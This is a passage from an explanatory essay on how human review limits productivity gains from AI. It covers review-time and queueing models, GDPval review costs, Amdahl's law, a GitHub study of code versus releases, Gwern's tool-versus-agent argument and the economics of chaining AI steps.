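*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*).

Here *p*₀ is the chance of an error before any review, and *p*∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts. The speed of review is *κ*, called the reviewer's verification skill. If *κ* is 2 per hour, half an hour of review removes about 63% of the removable errors, and the next half hour removes about 63% of the rest.

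An escaped error costs *μ* hours of rework on average, meaning human time that people spend later on errors that passed review. The average human time per deliverable is therefore

*r* + *p*(*r*)*μ*.

A longer review raises the first term and lowers the second. Leaving waiting aside for the moment, the sum is smallest when one more minute of review saves exactly one minute of expected rework. Setting the derivative to zero gives

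*r* = ln[*κ*(*p*₀ − *p*∞)*μ*] / *κ*.

Suppose 30% of the AI system's code changes contain an error, no review can get this below 2%, *κ* is 2 per hour, and an escaped error causes eight hours of rework. These values are invented. The engineer should then review each change for 0.75 hours. Errors will still escape in 8.25% of changes, and review and rework together will take 1.41 hours per change. Without any review, rework alone would take 2.4 hours per change, so reviewing saves about an hour.

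If a better AI system makes fewer errors and nothing else changes, the cheapest policy changes as follows.

| Chance of an error in the draft | Cheapest review | Chance that an error escapes | Review and rework together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 minutes | 8.25% | 1.41 hours |
| 15% | 22 minutes | 8.25% | 1.03 hours |
| 10% | 7 minutes | 8.25% | 0.78 hours |
| 5% | none | 5% | 0.40 hours |

The drafts become three times as reliable between the first row and the third, but the accepted work doesn't improve, because a firm that minimises human time uses the whole improvement to shorten its reviews. Once the chance of an error in the draft is 8.25% or lower, skipping review takes the least human time, because even the first minute of review would save less than a minute of rework.

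*κ*, which represents measurement cost in the model, depends on the work as well as the reviewer. For the analysis of cancellations, where checking the work means redoing it, *κ* might be 0.5 instead of 2. With the other values as in the first row, the best review then lasts 14 minutes and lowers the total only from 2.40 hours to 2.39. A firm trying to minimize cost may therefore stop reviewing either because the AI system has become reliable or because review catches too little to be worth the time. In the second case, 27% of the analyses still contain an error when the manager accepts them.

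More harmful errors justify longer reviews, though not in proportion. If an escaped error wastes 40 hours instead of eight, the best review of a code change takes 1.55 hours, about twice as long, and the total is 2.85 hours. The formula covers only the losses that somebody includes in *μ*. If an error mainly hurts customers and the firm never hears from them, the firm will leave out their losses and calculate that a short review is best.

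To test whether AI saves any human time at all, Bartolucci and Vivo compare *r* + *p*(*r*)*μ* with the time a person would need to do the job by hand. This is a much harder test to pass than whether the AI system drafts quickly. The engineer in the first row gains only if writing the change himself would take more than 1.41 hours. The model doesn't include the time the manager also has to spend specifying each piece.

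### When deliverables wait for a reviewer

An AI system can finish ten code changes in a morning, and all ten may need the same engineer. Bartolucci and Vivo model his queue with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the early 1930s. Items arrive at random at an average rate *λ* per hour, and each needs *m* hours of human attention on average. The reviewing team supplies *C* hours of attention per hour, so it is busy for a share *ρ* = *λm*/*C* of the time. The average wait before anyone starts on an item is

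*W_q* = [*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c_s*²)/2] × [*m*/*C*].

The first factor grows without limit as the team approaches full use. The second depends on how much the time per item varies. *c_s*² is the variance of that time divided by the square of its mean, so it is zero when every item takes equally long. The third is the average time the team needs for one item.

With one engineer, *C* is 1. The last row of this table counts the rework as part of the same job, as if he did it straight after the review.

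| Changes arriving per hour | Time each change needs | Share of the engineer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 minutes | 50% | 0.25 hours |
| 1.2 | 30 minutes | 60% | 0.375 hours |
| 1.8 | 30 minutes | 90% | 2.25 hours |
| 1.2 | 30 minutes, and four more hours for 5% of changes | 84% | 4.7 hours |

Raising arrivals from 1.0 to 1.8 an hour increases the work by 80% but makes the wait nine times as long. When reviewers are busy for 90% of the day, work waits more than two hours before anybody opens it, even though the firm may think it is using its reviewers well.

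The rework in the last row has a larger effect, although it raises the average time per change only from 30 minutes to 42. If every change took 42 minutes, the wait would be about 1.8 hours. The other 2.9 hours arise because some changes take much longer than others. While the engineer spends four hours on one repair, about five new changes arrive and wait behind it.

Uneven task times also cause what Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance wedge, in which AI lowers the average human time per task but lengthens the average wait. In their illustration, a task takes one hour by hand and varies little. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks come back for rework, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. When tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 0.55 hours for manual work and 0.71 for AI-assisted work. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, manual work has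 the longer wait, because a team working by hand is then so close to overload that any saving in average time greatly shortens its queue.

The wedge is a difference in waiting time, but a manager usually cares more about when the task is done. Including both the wait and the work, the manual task in this illustration takes 1.55 hours and the AI-assisted one about 1.56, because the faster work makes up for nearly all of the longer wait. The wedge would do a firm much harm only if repairs were rarer and larger than these. Such repairs are quite possible with software, where a fault in billing code can occupy a team for a week.

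AI can also bring an overloaded team's work within its capacity, provided review and rework together take less time than manual work. With the same illustrative values and 1.1 tasks arriving per hour, one person working by hand falls further behind every day. Sending more than about 61% of the tasks through AI would bring the load below capacity. Waits would still be very long just above that share, so the firm would want to send well over 61%.

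### Why a busy reviewer checks less

A longer queue makes each minute of review more expensive, because it delays everything behind the current item. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that a rational reviewer responds by checking less. In this part of the model, the reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error. An hour of review costs *θ*, which rises with congestion, an escaped error costs *K*, and for simplicity enough review can catch any error. The reviewer should check a draft only if *π* exceeds

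*π*\* = *θ*/(*κK*).

Suppose again that *κ* is 2 per hour and that an escaped error costs as much as eight hours of work. With no queue, an hour of review costs one hour of work, and the engineer should check every draft with more than a 6.25% chance of an error. If a queue triples the cost of his time, that threshold rises to 18.75%. He should also spend less time on the drafts he does check. For a draft with a 30% chance of an error, the optimal review time falls from 47 minutes to 14.

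Reviewing only the drafts whose chance of an error exceeds a threshold can go wrong when work is both heavier and riskier than usual, as at the end of a quarter. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculated examples, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. Reviewing them takes more time, which lengthens the queue, so each minute of review holds up more drafts. The threshold therefore rises from about 11% to 33%, and drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of an error go through unread.

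Psychologists have found that people watching automated systems become more complacent when they have more work. The model produces similar behaviour without any lapse of attention, so telling reviewers to be more careful may not help much, but adding reviewers or reducing submissions would.

The conclusion assumes that congestion raises the cost of review time, *θ*, but leaves *K* fixed. If the engineer has to repair the escaped errors himself, though, the repairs take up the same scarce hours as the reviews, and congestion makes both more expensive. If repairs were the only cost of an error, the two effects would cancel, and the threshold would stay at 6.25% however long the queue became.

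A reviewer may even do better to check more when a queue forms, because review also prevents the long repairs that hold everybody up. In the earlier example with eight-hour repairs, the best review length without a queue was 0.75 hours. If one change arrives every two hours, the average wait is 5.8 hours with a 0.75-hour review and 5.2 hours with a one-hour review.

A busy reviewer has good reason to check less mainly when someone else will have to deal with the errors. This is common. The engineer who approves a change may not be the one who gets called at night when it fails, and a marketing editor doesn't answer the complaints about an offer. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly argue that AI will look cheaper than it is if the errors reviewers miss fall to customers, auditors or another department. A firm that sends errors back to the people who approved them gives those people a reason to keep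 checking, and gets more accurate figures for what AI costs.

The model has not been tested against field data. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their parameter values for illustration and leave calibration to future work. They expect the variability of AI-assisted work to be the hardest thing to measure, since it depends on rare failures that may come to light months later. They also treat the reviewers as one pool, whereas in most firms a few senior people are the bottleneck, and AI may relieve junior staff while overloading senior staff. In the basic model, tasks arrive at a constant average rate, and bursts would lengthen the waits. That rate also stays the same when a firm adopts AI, although people who can get a draft in a minute will probably ask for more drafts. For now, the formulas can't predict how long a firm's queues will be, and they are best used to work out which quantities it should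 record, above all the rework.

### What experts spend on reviewing AI work

The best published figures for review time come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as accounting and engineering, and asked other experts to compare AI deliverables with human ones without knowing which was which. For the 220 public tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the task and 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to assess a deliverable. At median wages, doing the task cost $361 and assessing a deliverable cost $86.

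Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. She waits for the model to finish, which takes *M* minutes, and reviews the result for *R* minutes. The model's deliverable beats the human one with probability *w*. If it doesn't, she does the whole task herself in *H* minutes. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *M* was under five minutes and *w* was 39%. The formula gives about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert working alone. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but after review and redoing the speed gain was 12%. The last column below covers a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

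| Model | Deliverables that beat the expert's | Speed relative to the expert, without review | With one try, then redoing | With repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

Using GPT-4o made the professional slower, even though it produced output faster than the other three models. With these review times, trying a model once saves time only if it succeeds in more than about 28% of cases, because otherwise she spends more time reading failures than the successes save her. Savings in money were slightly larger than savings in time. With GPT-5, trying once cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18, and trying repeatedly cut it by a factor of 1.63.

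All four models are old by now, and newer ones should succeed more often. That reduces the time spent redoing work, but not the time spent on review. If *w* rose to 80% and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 194 minutes, more than half of it review. Even a model that always succeeded would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes checking every deliverable. But the formula in the previous part of the argument suggests that she would shorten her reviews as the drafts improved, and eventually stop reviewing.

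Several features of the calculation make AI look worse than it is. The model's work has to beat an experienced professional's, though a manager would often accept something slightly worse. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If the professional accepted everything else, she would redo about 18% of tasks and work 2.2 times as fast as without AI. The graders also had to read the request and its files for the first time and compare at least two deliverables, whereas a manager already knows what she asked for. The calculation also leaves out the review that human work often gets.

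Other features make AI look better. The tasks came with precise instructions and the necessary files, so the professional spends no time specifying them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The figures for repeated tries assume each new attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues consider this too harsh on the models, since a professional would correct her prompt and read faster the second time. But a model that fails a task once is also more likely to fail it again, and then she has spent another 109 minutes on it.

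The calculation also assumes that review always gives the right answer. Human graders agreed with one another in 71% of comparisons, which suggests that an hour or two of expert attention often doesn't settle which deliverable is better. If the professional had to redo one in ten of the GPT-5 deliverables she accepted, and each took as long as the original task, that would add about 16 minutes to the average task and remove more than a third of the 44 minutes she had saved. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, which included insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Such mistakes could do far more damage than rework, and the time estimates leave that damage out.

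*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same 220 tasks, mainly measures how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. For comparison, it uses deliverables from experts working alone and from experts using AI. The recorded time for experts using AI covers setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting for the AI system, review and correction. When the results are weighted by the size of each sector and occupation, these experts took about 23% less time than those working alone, making them roughly 1.3 times as fast. The study doesn't separate review time from the rest.

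The assisted experts seem to have produced better work too. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 without human help, and its deliverables matched or beat those of assisted experts only about half as often as they matched or beat those of unassisted experts. An AI judge made these comparisons and agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, some of the time people spent prompting and correcting probably went into improving quality, which a figure for time saved does not measure.

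On the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts, it needed about 84% less time than they did. The figure covers only those tasks, which Zeinali and colleagues could identify because they already had an expert's deliverable to compare with each of the model's. A firm with a new task has no such deliverable, so its reviewers have to spend time finding out whether the AI system's work is good enough.

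## How far the human steps limit the total gain

When an AI system does part of a job and people do the rest, making the system faster helps less and less, because the human part takes up a growing share of the remaining time. Suppose a change to the software company's import code used to take ten working days. People spent two days deciding what the change should do, reviewing it and approving its release, and eight days writing and testing the code. An AI system that writes and tests ten times as fast cuts the eight days to 0.8. The whole change then takes 2.8 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the system needed no time, the change would still take two days, which is five times as fast as before.

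Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with several processors. If people account for a share *h* of the original time and AI speeds up the rest by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/*h*.

| Share of the original time that people take | AI ten times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
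|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the example, people now account for 2 of the remaining 2.8 days, or 71%. Doubling the AI system's speed again would save 0.4 days, while halving the human time would save one day.

The formula assumes that people do only what they did before. Giving work to an AI system adds steps, such as writing a specification that a programmer who knew the product would not have needed. If these steps add a day, the change can't take less than three days, and the limit falls from 5 to 3.3. The previous section's estimate that an expert with a perfect model would work only about 3.6 times as fast follows the same arithmetic, with review as the part that doesn't get shorter.

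Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes. A firm that cares more about how many jobs it finishes can do somewhat better, because an engineer can review one change while the AI system writes another. If each change used to take ten days of staff time and now takes two, the same staff can finish up to five times as many, even if the AI system works only ten times as fast as they did. Changes start to queue for review as output approaches that limit.

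### When every step has to go right

The economist Michael Kremer made a related argument about output in 1993, which he called the O-ring theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his model, the value of a product depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of the rest.

Suppose a product needs ten steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, and fails if any step goes wrong. It succeeds 35% of the time. If AI does eight of the steps without error, the success rate rises to 81%. Further improvements in AI can't raise that rate while people do the other two steps as before.

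Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied this "weak link" reasoning to whole economies. In one of his models, fully automating the tasks that account for a share *s* of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is Amdahl's limit with spending in place of time. If AI does everything that now takes 80% of spending, output can grow at most fivefold.

### How much more software programmers released

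In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for weak links in the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing software and developing it together. They compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code across many files while the developer watches and approves. Asynchronous agents take a task, such as fixing a bug, work on it alone and propose a change.

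GitHub's records show how far each piece of work got. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a commit. They then open a pull request to ask other people to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. Each project has its own repository, and from time to time somebody packages a version of it as a release. At each stage after the first, somebody has to choose, check and combine the earlier work, which resembles the splitting and assembling done by the software company's manager.

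The researchers could not assign tools at random, so they matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did. They used the second developer's activity from exactly a year earlier, which kept out people who were using AI without leaving a public trace. Both developers had to be active on the matching date and similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. The researchers then measured how much each developer's weekly output changed from its own earlier average. They relied on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people experiment heavily with a new tool at first. For example, developers' commits rose by 259% in the week after they started using an agent.

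| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

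The last column adds up the separate effects of all three generations of tools, for a total of 17 times as many lines of code changed but only 1.3 times as many releases published. No group of developers was observed going from no AI to all three tools. The autocomplete figures come from 2022, while the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

Two checks suggest that AI caused most of the rise in coding. People often take up a new tool when they are about to work harder anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting gain in commits. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on any machine, gained about 23%, though Docker may well have made them more productive. Both results are far below the 109% for synchronous agents.

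The averages probably overstate the gain a firm would see from its full-time staff, because each developer counts equally and occasional programmers gained most. Among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged more than 20 commits a week beforehand, autocomplete raised commits by 21%, synchronous agents by 62% and asynchronous agents by 7%. Together these gains amount to about 1.9 times as many commits, compared with 2.8 times for the average developer.

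The figures for releases are also the least certain. The researchers had to leave out most developers because they had published no releases before adopting a tool. Anthropic's Claude Code raised releases by 29%, but the other two tools with separate results, GitHub's synchronous agent and OpenAI's Codex, raised them by about 1% or less, with wide margins of error. Different kinds of developer chose different tools, which could explain some of the gap.

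### What the drop from code to releases can prove

Human bottlenecks are a plausible reason for the drop, but the researchers didn't time anybody reviewing or assembling code. AI systems also tend to write wordy code, so some of the extra lines may add nothing. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness doesn't inflate the number of commits or releases. They add that output also drops from stage to stage with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion.

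A harder problem is that the units being counted can grow. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains twice as many improvements, so a count of releases will miss the gain. Lines changed rose much more than commits, so the average commit grew. If part of that growth was useful work, the count of finished products understates what AI contributed.

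The researchers also looked at app stores to see whether more software reached users. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps on Google's Android store had been declining for years but recovered a little, while growth on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

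Use did not rise with supply. Each month's new apps, as a group, attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier groups had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. If users' attention is the limit, a firm that removes every person from its production process will still not sell more.

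Demirer and colleagues list other limits. They could judge quality only indirectly, and they did not cover software that companies build for internal use. Their public records identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent in November 2025, though these people used it mostly in public projects. Generative AI has gone furthest in software, so the numbers may not apply to marketing or accounting. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its AI tools, supplied confidential data on their use and has a commercial interest in the results. The Mack Institute for Innovation Management at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator provided part of the funding.

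The results also reflect the tools at one point in time, and those tools keep improving. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

### How easily AI output can replace human effort

Demirer and colleagues summarise the weak link with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, the two would have to be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

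A formula with two equally weighted inputs shows how little 0.25 allows. Let *A* be the amount of AI output and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. The total is

*Y* = [½*A*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*,

where *σ* is the elasticity. At *σ* = 0.25, *ρ* is −3. If *H* stays at 1 and *A* grows without limit, *A*^−3 shrinks to nothing, and *Y* approaches (½)^(−1/3), which is 1.26. Unlimited AI output therefore raises the total by only 26%.

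| Elasticity of substitution | AI output doubles | AI output grows tenfold | Unlimited AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.39 times | 2.55 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times | no limit |

The first doubling of AI output gives similar results at every elasticity in the table, so early gains from AI are a poor guide to the limit on the total gain. At an elasticity of 0.25, that doubling already achieves most of the possible gain.

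Demirer and colleagues' model fit best with a weight of about 0.75 on the earlier stage's output and 0.25 on human effort, rather than the equal weights used for illustration. With these weights, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by 59%, but that gain has to pass through four more stages, each with its own fixed human effort. The 228% increase in code that came with autocomplete should therefore raise releases by 9.1%, close to the observed 10%. Unlimited code would raise releases by about 9.5%.

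The estimate of 0.25 rests on very little data. The researchers chose two values to match five results for autocomplete, and assumed that the same values hold at every stage. They used autocomplete because it only helps with writing code. When they applied the fitted model to synchronous agents, its predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low, probably because agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising a change for its reviewer. Similarly, asynchronous agents increased pull requests more than commits, since they open pull requests themselves. A tool that takes over a late stage avoids all the bottlenecks before it, so a modest improvement there can add more finished work than a large improvement in writing code.

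The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which the researchers call a significant simplification. Suppose every unit of code needs exactly one unit of review. If the reviewers' hours can't change, faster coding doesn't raise output. But if the programmers spend the time they save on reviewing, output rises as Amdahl's law predicts, which is also the result the formula gives at an elasticity of 0.5. A low estimate of the elasticity may therefore partly reflect that people haven't yet rearranged their work.

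Mert Demirer advises managers to do that rearranging. In an interview with the MIT Sloan School of Management, which Eastwood published as *AI boosts worker productivity*, he recommended smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. He thinks AI can also cut the red tape around approvals, as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of what the software company's manager does when she reads a draft does depend on that knowledge.

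### Whether competition will remove the people

If human steps slow production, a firm that removes them can outcompete firms that keep them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that this pressure will destabilize any arrangement that limits AI to advising people. In the essay, a tool AI answers questions or recommends actions that people approve and carry out, while an agent AI acts by itself.

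Gwern's argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which the steps that are not sped up limit the total gain. As AI speeds up everything else, replacing the person brings a larger gain. Eventually a firm will accept a replacement that is worse in many respects if it is faster or cheaper. Gwern adds that customers want results, and that good advice is a substitute for them.

High-frequency trading is a clear case. Firms profit from price differences that last a tiny fraction of a second. Gwern points out that if a person caused half of the delay in each decision, faster software could at most double the speed of trading. In practice, a person would cause nearly all of the delay and miss the opportunity, so nobody approves individual trades. The risk of this became clear in 2012, when faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

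People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who only supervise also lose the skill to notice errors, so their approval can become a formality.

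Gwern expects agents to become more intelligent as well, because a system that can choose what data to learn from and how long to think should learn more efficiently. An agent can also decline to act, so it is at least as good as a tool if it has learned when acting doesn't help.

However, tools and agents might specialise instead of competing. Training a large model to predict text from a fixed collection takes enormous computing power and involves no action in the world. A little further training can then turn the model into a chatbot or an agent. On this view, the tool supplies most of the intelligence, and firms add agency where they need it. This view described the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 well. It fits current systems less well, because AI companies have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results.

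Specialisation answers the claim about intelligence but not the commercial argument. A firm can still replace people with an agent built on a model that learned mostly by prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives commercial demand as the reason AI companies are making their systems more agentic.

### Why a costly human step may stay

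A firm gains a competitive advantage from removing a bottleneck only if it can do without what the bottleneck provided. In the example of a ten-day code change, human review and approval took two of the remaining 2.8 days. They are an obvious place to save time, but we can't tell from those figures whether the changes would still work without them. If review catches errors that would take longer to repair afterwards, removing it makes the whole process slower.

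The same shortage makes the people more valuable. In the ten-step product, improving one human step from 90% to 95% reliability raises the chance of success by about two percentage points when every other step is 90% reliable. Once AI does eight steps perfectly, the same improvement adds 4.5 points. A firm in that position has more reason to hire good reviewers, pay them well and give them better tools, but it also has more reason to replace them. It can't decide which to do from the bottleneck alone.

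An elasticity of 0.25 means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. It doesn't settle how far the human steps limit the total gain, because an AI system that reviews code competently would be a different kind of input. Such a system might remove the bottleneck, or it might only produce reports that somebody has to read.

Chess players could find out that people had become a liability because every game has a clear result, and teams could compare thousands of games played with and without human choices. The software company has no comparable record for its cancellation rate, which also depends on prices, rivals and the season. If it removed the manager's review and the rate didn't change for a year, it might not know whether her review had been unnecessary or the company had been lucky.

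Delay also costs most firms much less than it costs a trading firm. Suppose the offer to small businesses waits three days for approval, and ten customers who would have accepted it leave in that time. If each was worth $500, the wait cost $5,000. The company should look for a way to approve offers faster, but it may reasonably pay that much to avoid sending a wrong discount to 40,000 people. A rival that skips the check gains $5,000 per campaign until it sends out an offer with a mistake like that.

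Even trading firms keep some human control over their programs. People set narrow limits in advance, and the programs act within them without approval, so this control doesn't slow down each trade. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

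Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate how much a whole economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. He modelled growth from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers find new ideas but never works without people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job in production or research, and firms can create more of them by buying computing power.

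Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. An AI agent could do the work of one to ten people in production and up to 20 in research. Agents could begin to multiply faster than the hardware they run on between 2026 and 2030.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 times |
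| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A small number of runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

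Much of this result follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He treats AI agents as perfect substitutes for workers, so he assumes that human steps don't hold agents back. If the economy has ten agents for every person, each as productive as a person, its supply of labour is 11 times as large. If the elasticity of substitution between agents and people were instead 0.25, with equal weights, no number of agents could raise the combined input by more than 26%. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labour, and that growth in Agent World would be much lower if that continued.

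The tools in Tool World are also unusually limited. They make researchers more productive, and everyone else benefits only through the researchers' ideas. In Tool World, an AI system that drafts an accountant's report in five minutes adds nothing directly to the accountant's output. The software company's first arrangement, in which AI produces whole pieces of work and people judge them, would fall between the two worlds, so the gap between those worlds is a poor estimate of how much that arrangement limits the total gain.

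The most influential unknown is how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and calls the range extremely speculative. The share of national income that goes into computing hardware and the productivity of agents in research also matter a great deal. In the model, the largest gains appear only when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and economies where they make up less than a quarter grow only slightly faster than Tool World.

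Agent World also assumes that its systems are safe and do what people want, and that job losses cause no disruption. Sytsma treats Agent World's advantage as an upper bound. He calculates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual output in 2025 to offset it, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a modest threshold if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. However, the calculation stops in 2045, and the loss from keeping AI as a tool would be larger if the gap kept widening after that.

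## When it is cheaper to review only the end of a longer stretch

A firm can reduce the human part of AI work by letting the AI system carry out several steps in a row and having a person review only the last result. At the software company, the analysis of cancellations involves collecting customer records, matching them with the log of failed imports, comparing groups of customers and writing up the findings. The manager can review only the report instead of doing four reviews, one for each step, but a mistake in any step can spoil the report, and then she has to send the whole job back.

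*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off. Mert Demirer also co-wrote the study of GitHub developers, which was a separate project with other co-authors.

### Steps and chains

In the model, production is a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A firm can handle each step in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, the AI system does the work, and a person writes the request and reviews the result. In an automated step, the system passes its result to the next AI step without anyone reviewing it. An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which the last is augmented and the rest are automated. A single augmented step counts as a chain of one.

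In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, she has three tasks left: defining the question, requesting and judging the report, and presenting it.

Each attempt at an augmented step takes *t* hours of her time, and the system succeeds with probability *q*. After a failure she has it try again, so it needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and the step costs *t*/*q* hours. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so its expected cost in human time is

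*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

where *t* is the time she needs to request and review the last step alone. Adding a step to the chain doesn't make any single review longer, but it lowers the chance of success, so she has to review more attempts.

The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a firm can easily find the cheapest one if it knows the times and probabilities. It works forward from the first step and records the lowest cost of finishing everything up to each point. Each step is either manual or the end of a chain that began at that step or earlier. For a job with 20 steps, that means comparing 20 manual options and 210 chains.

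### Equal steps with an hour per review

The invented numbers below show when it is cheaper to review only the end of a chain. In this example, every step has the same chance of success and every review takes an hour, however long the chain is. The last two columns describe a job long enough for the firm to divide it into chains of any length.

| Chance that AI completes a step | Five steps, each reviewed | Five steps as one chain | Cheapest chain length | Human time per step at that length |
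|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.33 hours | 12.86 hours | 2 steps | 1.39 hours |
| 80% | 6.25 hours | 3.05 hours | 4 or 5 steps | 37 minutes |
| 90% | 5.56 hours | 1.69 hours | 9 or 10 steps | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 5.05 hours | 1.05 hours | 99 or 100 steps | 1.6 minutes |

Between the first row and the last, the time needed to review all five steps separately falls by about 39%, and it can't fall below five hours. The time needed for the chain falls by more than 90%.

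Reviewing only the end of a chain of *n* steps costs less than reviewing each step separately when *q*^(*n* − 1) is greater than 1/*n*, where *q* is the probability that the system completes a step. This requires *q* to be above about 0.67 for five steps, 0.77 for ten and 0.955 for 100. The threshold rises only modestly with length because a longer chain also saves more reviews.

The chain length that takes the least human time is about 1/(−ln *q*) steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a job of 100 steps takes 111 hours of human time when somebody reviews every step, and about 29 hours when they review after every ten. Reviewing only at the end would take nearly 38,000 hours, because almost every attempt would fail. The same arithmetic applies to Simon's watchmakers, because a rejected chain has to be started again, like an unfinished watch that has fallen to pieces.

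At the chain length that takes the least human time, only about 37% of attempts succeed, and the reviewer rejects the rest. This calculation includes only human time, so a firm that pays for each AI attempt or has a deadline should use shorter chains.

### Why AI can get a step that a person does better

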